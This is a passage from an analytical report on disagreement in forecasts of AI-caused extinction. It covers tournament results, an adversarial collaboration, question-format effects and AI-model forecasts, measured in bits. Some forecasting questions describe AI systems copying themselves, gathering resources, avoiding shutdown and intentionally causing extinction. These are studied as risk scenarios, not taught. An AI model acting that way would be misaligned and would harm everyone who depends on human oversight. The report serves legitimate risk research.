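Very small numbers are also hard to interpret. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. Two people who both think extinction by 2030 is practically out of the question might write 0.01% and 0.0001%. That would add almost seven bits to the gap between them without any difference of opinion. (The institute's own test of question formats found that the public's answers can move much further than that.)

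Most of these explanations are weak for forecasts that run to 2100, unless many superforecasters doubted that anyone would build AGI this century. The remaining three bits of disagreement are therefore more likely to be about how dangerous AI is than about when AGI will be built.

They may not even be specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, superforecasters gave 0.074% and nuclear experts 0.55%, according to a comment on the announcement. The gap is half a percentage point, compared with 2.6 points for AI, but in bits it is 2.9, practically the same as for AI.

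### Eleven orders of magnitude

A group's median does not show how much its members agree. A sceptical blogger who has done paid work for the institute downloaded the individual answers and plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Among the 88 superforecasters, who had read the same background material, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude, or more than 36 bits.

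Differences between very small probabilities are too small to see on a percentage chart. If the chart runs from 0% to 100% and is ten centimetres high, half of the superforecasters' estimates fall within the bottom 0.4 millimetres. Estimates of 0.3% and one in a billion look the same, although they are over 21 bits apart in log-odds.

Some participants answered exactly 0%, which a logarithmic chart can't show, so the blogger plotted these answers as one in a quadrillion. The blogger left them out of the standard deviations, which therefore understate the spread, but kept them in the medians and quartiles. Quartiles depend only on the order of the answers, so the choice of one in a quadrillion doesn't affect them as long as fewer than a quarter of the group answered zero.

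A full range depends on the two most extreme people, so comparing it with the gap between two medians is a bit unfair. A better comparison uses the lowest tenth of the superforecasters. Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave 0.00002%, and the blogger found that this wouldn't put him in that tenth. So at least one superforecaster in ten was more than 14 bits below the group's median, while the medians of superforecasters and AI experts are only three bits apart.

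The AI experts' answers for 2100 were less scattered. Apart from two very low ones, they ran fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, though the part of that range below 50% still covers at least ten bits. The same experts' answers for 2030 spread over about ten orders of magnitude. The fifteen specialists in existential risk nearly agreed about 2100, with answers within one or two orders of magnitude, but their answers for 2030 also varied widely. The disagreement about 2030 therefore exists within the groups as well as between them.

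Much of the 36 bits makes little difference to what a government should do. Forecasts of one in a billion and one in a trillion are ten bits apart, but either is a reason to spend the money on something else, and probably no one has evidence that could support one over the other. The five bits between 0.1% and 3% matter far more to a decision.

People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Views on AI timelines or alignment can't easily explain this pattern. Perhaps some people think the world is fragile in general. Or perhaps people have habits with small numbers, and someone who writes 0.00001% for one unlikely disaster writes it for the others too. Either would widen the spread of AI forecasts for reasons that aren't specific to AI.

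### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side changed the other's views much. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people with limited time and attention looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and worried less about being embarrassed by the result the further away it was.

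In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that these participants overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

The first finding can be explained without bias. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give unremarkable answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100, even if she fears embarrassment equally in both cases. Bayesians who start from different priors also don't have to converge. The second finding is harder to explain without bias, because a person who has listened carefully to her opponents should at least know what they think.

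Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. During the tournament, they had argued in written comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. The same person had spent ninety minutes on a first forecast for one pandemic question. Another thought that experts and superforecasters had each become stubborn out of loyalty to their own team. One participant found that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning, but knew that another participant had the opposite complaint.

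The institute later gave a smaller group far more time to argue about AI, and they hardly converged either. This suggests that bad discussions weren't the only reason the tournament's forecasters failed to converge.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

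They did differ on AI. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, and the weight of evidence this provides for the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters':

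| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Evidence for the experts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results together are probably worth only two or three bits of evidence, because one surprise explains them all: language models improved faster than expected in general. If the results were independent, they would add up to six bits, enough to take someone who trusted the groups equally on AI progress to odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

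The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect more progress from the technology they know best. That tendency would have helped their AI forecasts and hurt their hydrogen forecasts, so their greater accuracy on AI is only modest evidence that they understood it better.

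The superforecasters' record on AI hasn't improved since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

This doesn't show that superforecasters also underestimated the danger. If they had adopted the experts' 9% probability of AGI by 2030 and kept their own view of what would follow, their probability of extinction by 2030 would have risen from 0.0001% to 0.0009%, still less than a twentieth of the experts'.

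### No link between accuracy and alarm

The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. When the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, none of the groups stood out as more or less alarmed. (In a separate sample of the public, the more accurate people did give lower risks, but they were much less accurate than the tournament's participants to begin with.)

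The test couldn't have shown much about whether skill at forecasting is related to being right about extinction, because the experts who worried about AI and those who didn't had made very similar near-term predictions. If both sides give an event the same probability, its Bayes factor is 1 and it is no evidence about who is right, however surprising it is to everyone.

Many of the questions were also easy to answer. Simple rules that predicted no change or continued the latest trend both beat the typical participant, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone can do well on such questions by always predicting no change, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a person can foresee a rare event that does happen.

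Success in other forecasting competitions isn't clear evidence for low estimates either. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that forecasters whom Scott Alexander had praised for repeated success, including the group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of catastrophe from AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might explain why they noticed the pattern, since their own estimate was also higher.

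More questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. If he affirms that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts' timeline over the superforecasters' by 3.2 bits, because the experts gave that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' timeline by only 0.1 bits, because both groups thought that outcome much more likely.

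### Forecasts that nobody can score

The questions about extinction itself will do even less to distinguish the two groups. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity survives to the end of 2030 was 99.9999%, and the experts' was 99.98%. If humanity does survive, that result will provide only 0.0003 bits of evidence in the superforecasters' favour. The usual scoring rules can't usefully separate the two forecasts. The Brier score would penalize the experts' median by 0.00000004 and the superforecasters' by even less.

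Even survival to 2100 would provide only 0.04 bits of evidence for a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3%. The two forecasts differ by three bits, and providing that much evidence would take nearly eighty repetitions of the years from 2022 to 2100, all without an extinction.

Extinction would be strong evidence for the higher forecasts, but nobody would be left to observe it. Observers can therefore only ever see evidence for the lower forecasts, and that evidence is too weak to matter. It is even harder to test a forecast of one in a million against a forecast of one in a billion, because no one will ever see a result that distinguishes them.

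Scoring works when the same situation can occur many times, as it can in a computer game. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the institute's experiments with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like, then compare a forecaster's probability with the true frequency. This could show whether someone estimates probabilities well, though a person who forecasts *Freeciv* well may know nothing about AI.

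### Building a longer record

The institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific, measurable predictions about AI and checks them over time. Narayanan advises the panel, and *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* says he considers it extremely valuable. This is consistent with his view that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI, because most of the panel's questions will have answers.

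In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses four of the most capable models available. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute repeats this every week and publishes the median.

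The main question concerns an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the answers should be higher than for extinction. The panel's experts had answered a similar question in May and June:

| Deadline | AI models, 10 September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1.6 |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 1.4 |

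Harford's lower figure for 2050, below 5%, dates from about two weeks after the launch, and the weekly updates may explain the difference. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a gap of 2.4 bits.

The launch post contrasts the experts' numbers with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Amodei. But Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Even an organization that specializes in precise questions can mistake which event a P(doom) refers to.

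The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions, which is some reason to take the models' forecasts seriously. Alexander agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions, but gives two reasons for caution. First, about a year earlier, the institute had found AI models much worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Second, both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. Earlier in 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts as one of their failures.

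The models' forecasts aren't independent of people's, either. The models were trained on human writing and can look up published forecasts while preparing their own, so their forecasts may partly repeat those of experts and superforecasters. It would be a mistake to treat them as a separate measurement of the same risk.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters are a more promising way to build a track record. The models estimate the probability that illness, deaths and economic damage from AI-related incidents will pass various levels, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. In a few years, it should be possible to check whether harms of a given size occur about as often as the models predict.

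Extrapolating from small incidents to the largest disasters requires an assumption about how quickly incidents become rarer as the death toll grows. Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one that kills at least 800 million people should happen about once in 8 million years. If they become only three times rarer, it should happen about once in 6,500 years. These two estimates are about ten bits apart, and a few decades of data on small incidents might not be enough to tell which assumption is right.

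## Experiments on question wording and on structured debate

Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a probability from a person, including the wording of the question and the format of the answer. It can change the number enormously. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events.

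The two medians are more than 20 bits apart, nearly seven times the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts on extinction from AI by 2100. (Some accounts of the test give 1 in 15 million, which would make the difference one bit smaller.)

### Which format misleads?

The institute switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time, so the result can't show which change lowered the answers. To separate the two effects, it would have needed two more versions, one asking for a percentage with the examples and one asking for odds without them.

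Either change could affect people's answers. People who answer in percentages mostly use whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible may write 1% because it looks tiny. To write 1 in 30 million as a percentage, she would need five zeros after the decimal point. With odds, she only has to choose a bigger number. But a list of very rare events may suggest to her that extinction belongs among them, and she may then pick a number close to the ones she has just read, which psychologists call anchoring.

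A rough check suggests that the second format misled people more. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 13,000. Half of the respondents in the second format therefore put humanity's risk at least 2,000 times lower than that of a typical mammal. People are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which is a reason for a lower estimate, but they also have nuclear weapons. Few respondents would probably defend such a low number if shown this comparison. But 5% isn't necessarily right either. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, and the percentage format may have influenced them too.

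Other polls from 2023 also found different levels of public concern depending on the question. When YouGov asked without giving a time frame, 44% of respondents thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause the end of the human race. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked about extinction from AI within ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely". It also asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war.

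The format test involved only the public, so we can only guess whether experts would shift as much. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, so they already use very small percentages and are less likely to stop at 1% out of habit. The AI experts' median of 3% for 2100 could be more sensitive to the format. But both groups answered in the same format, so the format can explain the gap between them only if it affected them differently. If odds and examples lowered the experts' answers by a tenth as many bits as the public's and did not change the superforecasters' answers, the gap for 2100 would shrink from three bits to one.

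### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why its forecasters had disagreed so persistently about AI. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

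The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all given extinction from AI less than 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to give more than 10%. The institute started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the distance between the groups does not show how far apart experts are in general.

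The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

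Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project's definition covered extinction and a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded futures in which AI permanently takes control but many people survive.

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
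|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 8.4 |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% | | |

The gap narrowed by 0.7 bits, and events outside the project probably caused much of that. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to pay attention to AI. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments or the public were responding better than they had expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, a reason closer to the debate itself. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which the question didn't count. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a number only to correct a typing error.

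Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other, as some readers had suspected after the tournament. At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptics' case closely matched the sceptics' own: many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical.

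The sceptics described the concerned group's case nearly as well. They mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial incentives to be careless. The main argument they left out was that survival also requires many things to go right, which is Soares's complaint about models like Carlsmith's. Only one concerned participant put it in those words, though, so the sceptics may not have heard it often.

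Rosenberg and colleagues regard all this as moderate evidence against a lack of understanding, which seems fair. Someone can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. There is also a selection effect, because the sceptics had kept their low estimates through months of argument in the tournament, and anyone persuaded during that time couldn't have joined the sceptical group. The project was therefore a hard test of whether debate can change minds, and people who have heard less of the debate might change their estimates more.

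### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of these into precise questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four.

Let U be a catastrophe by 2100 and C a "yes" to the possible crux. Each participant gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). The institute then calculated what her forecast would have to be after a "no":

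- P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% probability and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If she would raise her forecast to 28% after seeing this happen, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't happen by then, because her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 20%.

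A crux is more valuable to a forecaster the more it is expected to improve her forecast. The institute measured this improvement with the logarithmic scoring rule and compared it with the improvement from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The question in this example provides about 2% of the improvement that certainty would, which is about as good as the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group.

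A question can be informative to both people without bringing them together, so the institute also measured disagreement within pairs. If one person's probability is p and the other's is q, each would gain something under logarithmic scoring by adopting the other's forecast, supposing that the other is right. The two gains add up to:

- disagreement = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

Disagreement here is the gap in probability between two people's forecasts multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it combines the two ways of measuring distance between forecasts. The institute calculated the disagreement that would remain after a "yes" and after a "no", then averaged them. It weighted the average using a single probability of a "yes", which it got from the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

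The best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, could acquire resources, and could avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Pairing each of the 11 sceptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gives 121 pairs. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of those pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven.

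*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* uses a typical pair as an example, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases). Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which combine to 22%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 7.2 |
| If "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 7.6 |
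| If "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 6.9 |

This was the best question that 22 people and a research team could find in eight weeks. On the institute's measure, the answer would reduce the pair's disagreement by an expected 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and get 21.5 points. Averaging the last two rows directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point. The gap in log-odds would shrink by about 0.1 bits.

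Yael and Blake would move closer mainly because of a "no". A "yes" would push them further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes", going from 0.1% to 1%, a rise of 3.3 bits, but thought a "yes" only 1% likely.

### Why no short-term question closed the gap

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, their forecasts should move closer together once they see what has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a perfect crux. Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about extinction.

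The real participants disagreed about many such events, but they also disagreed about what the events would mean. These are the groups' median forecasts for some of the questions:

| By 2030 | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: catastrophe if "yes" / "no" | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: catastrophe if "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
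| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment convinces most experts | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

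Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, or by 2.4 bits, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts. One of them explained that these researchers think so differently from him that he saw no reason to follow them in either direction. The question would therefore be expected to increase disagreement. Among the other questions, the most informative for concerned participants were mostly about alignment, while those for sceptics were mostly about lethal technology and whether AI systems would seek power.

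Questions about economic growth and mandatory testing of AI models, both popular subjects in debates about AI, made no difference to the median person in either group. The growth question may have been a bad measure, since several participants thought 4% growth could easily happen without AI.

People also changed their minds about what an event would mean. One question asked whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe after a "yes" was 37%, above their usual 25%. In the version that took about an hour, it was 17%. The incidents had gone from a bad sign to a good one, perhaps because people had considered how governments would react. Each median comes from at most 11 people, but a difference of 1.5 bits between two rounds of the same project suggests that even careful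 forecasters' conditional probabilities aren't very stable.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term expectations explain little of the disagreement, but this applies only to the questions they tried, taken one at a time. Several surprises together could matter much more, but nobody forecast combinations. There is also a mathematical reason not to expect more from any single question. A sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that her forecast will rise to 1% or higher, because her current forecast would then have to be higher already. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the project, makes a similar point about pairs of forecasters, that if they could expect one question to resolve most of a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. This is likely when they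 have already discussed the question, but it isn't a rule, as the example of Alice and Bob shows.

Better questions may exist. For a related paper, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 candidate questions.

### Timelines and the next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups had different long-run expectations, including different timelines. Their forecasts of when highly capable AI would arrive seem at first to rule out timelines. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. In the model that multiplies the probability of arrival by the probability of danger, the probability of arrival is practically the same for both groups, so nearly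 all of the eight bits between them must come from the probability of danger.

But the participants disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never.

The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might need people long after AI can do 95% of them, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and it would be hard for an AI to control physical resources without robots. Sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. The two groups therefore agreed on when AI would outperform people at most mental work, but their timelines for AI that runs the world were four centuries apart.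 Whether timelines explain their disagreement depends on which of these two forecasts is used.

Even the second question depends on more than timing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on the summary whether it would count if people relied on AI advisers that really served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Two people could expect the same technology in the same year and give different answers because they describe the result differently.

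A question about economic growth gives a better test. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. Such growth would be far faster than any so far and would almost certainly require very capable AI. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

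Assuming that explosive growth happens removes only about a quarter of the disagreement about catastrophe, so differing views on growth are not its main source. Under that assumption, the median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% and the median concerned participant put it at 26%, a gap of 6.1 bits instead of 8.4.

Both groups were split on whether such growth would be a bad sign. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some argued that an economy can grow that fast only if people have AI under control, while others took the growth as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

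The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years. The harms included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such harm occurs | Sceptics | Concerned | Who gives more, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | Concerned, by 2.7 bits |
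| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% | Sceptics, by 2.1 bits |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% | Sceptics, by 4.6 bits |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% | Concerned, by 0.6 bits |

(The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, because medians needn't add up the way one person's probabilities do.)

Some of the sceptics' comments could be taken to mean that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will arrive. One sceptic said that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

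However, the institute changed both the deadline and the outcome between the two questions. The groups were about eight bits apart on an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 2.7 bits apart on the wider range of harms by the same date. Extending the deadline to 3023 then reduced the gap to 0.6 bits. In this order, changing the outcome removed about five bits and changing the deadline removed about two. The opposite order might give different shares, but nothing here suggests that the deadline accounted for most of the reduction.

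The two groups also seem to have had different harms in mind. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction caused by AI by 2100 add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35% for all the harms. The sceptics' medians for extinction add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for all the harms. For a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years, 30% from the sceptics and 40% from the concerned group, may therefore be largely about different events.

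The forecasts of extinction by 2100 also differ by cause, in a way that says something about alignment difficulty:

| Extinction by 2100 because | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 4.1 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 8.3 |
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 9.4 |

The gap is more than twice as wide when AI kills on purpose as when people use it to kill. Doubts about whether anything could kill everybody apply in all three cases, and doubts about how capable AI will be by 2100 also apply to some extent. These doubts could account for the four bits in the first row. The other four or five bits in the last row are more likely to come from disagreement about what AI systems will want and whether people can control them. This division is rough because deliberate misuse might need less capable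 AI than a takeover would, in which case timelines would matter more in the last row than in the first.

The difficulty of killing everyone explains less of the disagreement than the sceptics' arguments suggest. The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of the population within any five-year period before 2100. The sceptics said 1% and the concerned group said 32%, so the two groups were still 5.5 bits apart in log-odds.

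### Differences that go beyond AI

The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. According to Jhrosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

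A difference in prior odds would explain why so much discussion changed so little, because new evidence doesn't close such a gap if both sides weigh it alike. It also fits the tournament's finding that people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others. Nobody measured the participants' worldviews separately from their opinions about AI, so the researchers inferred the worldviews from the same arguments that the worldviews are supposed to explain. Someone may distrust theoretical arguments in general, or may have found these particular arguments weak and then given a general reason. The summary suggests testing whether the same people would divide the same way over a subject unrelated to AI.

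It also mentions possible differences in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which could mean that they were more conscientious. Most of them were also superforecasters, who had already persisted through a great many forecasting questions.

The two groups perhaps agreed more about what to do than one would expect from their forecasts. Several sceptics insisted that they were worried, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. That is correct for precautions whose burden is small enough to justify at 1%.

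### An evening at Harvard

People who are new to the subject may be easier to persuade than people who have taken part in a forecasting tournament. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

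About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. The main question used the wording of AI Impacts' general extinction question, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. With each answer set to the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, an increase of 0.4 bits in log-odds.

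Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and those who said they had known least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

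The pattern would fit newcomers hearing the arguments for the first time. Because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, it would also fit people who had just been persuaded deciding afterwards that they hadn't known much before. The fall among experts comes from two people.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, comparing the hypothesis that 83% of changes are upward with the hypothesis that upward and downward changes are equally likely. They chose 83% because it was the proportion they observed, which gives the first hypothesis an unfair advantage. Treating every proportion as equally likely beforehand gives a Bayes factor of about 590, which is still strong evidence that the answers really rose but doesn't identify the cause.

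The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of sitting through an event about extinction and then answering the same question again. Some people may have answered to please the speaker, though the answers were anonymous. People who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second survey. Field's experiment with reading passages had a comparison group and found no significant change, but it had few participants, and they were AI experts.

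The audience wasn't typical either. These people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and before anyone spoke their median was already far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Some of that difference probably comes from the question, which assumed that nobody impedes AI companies and so ruled out much of what optimists are counting on.

The seven ranges may also have raised the answers. The lowest was "under 5%" and the middle one was "roughly a coin flip", which made 50% look like the middle of the scale, whereas the examples in the format test made very small numbers seem normal. More than half of the tournament's AI experts and nearly all of the project's sceptics would have had to choose the lowest range, whether they believed 4% or one in a billion. A sceptic who went from 0.1% to 4% after hearing Soares would have moved by more than five bits,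 but the survey would have recorded no change.

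## Combining divergent forecasts into one number

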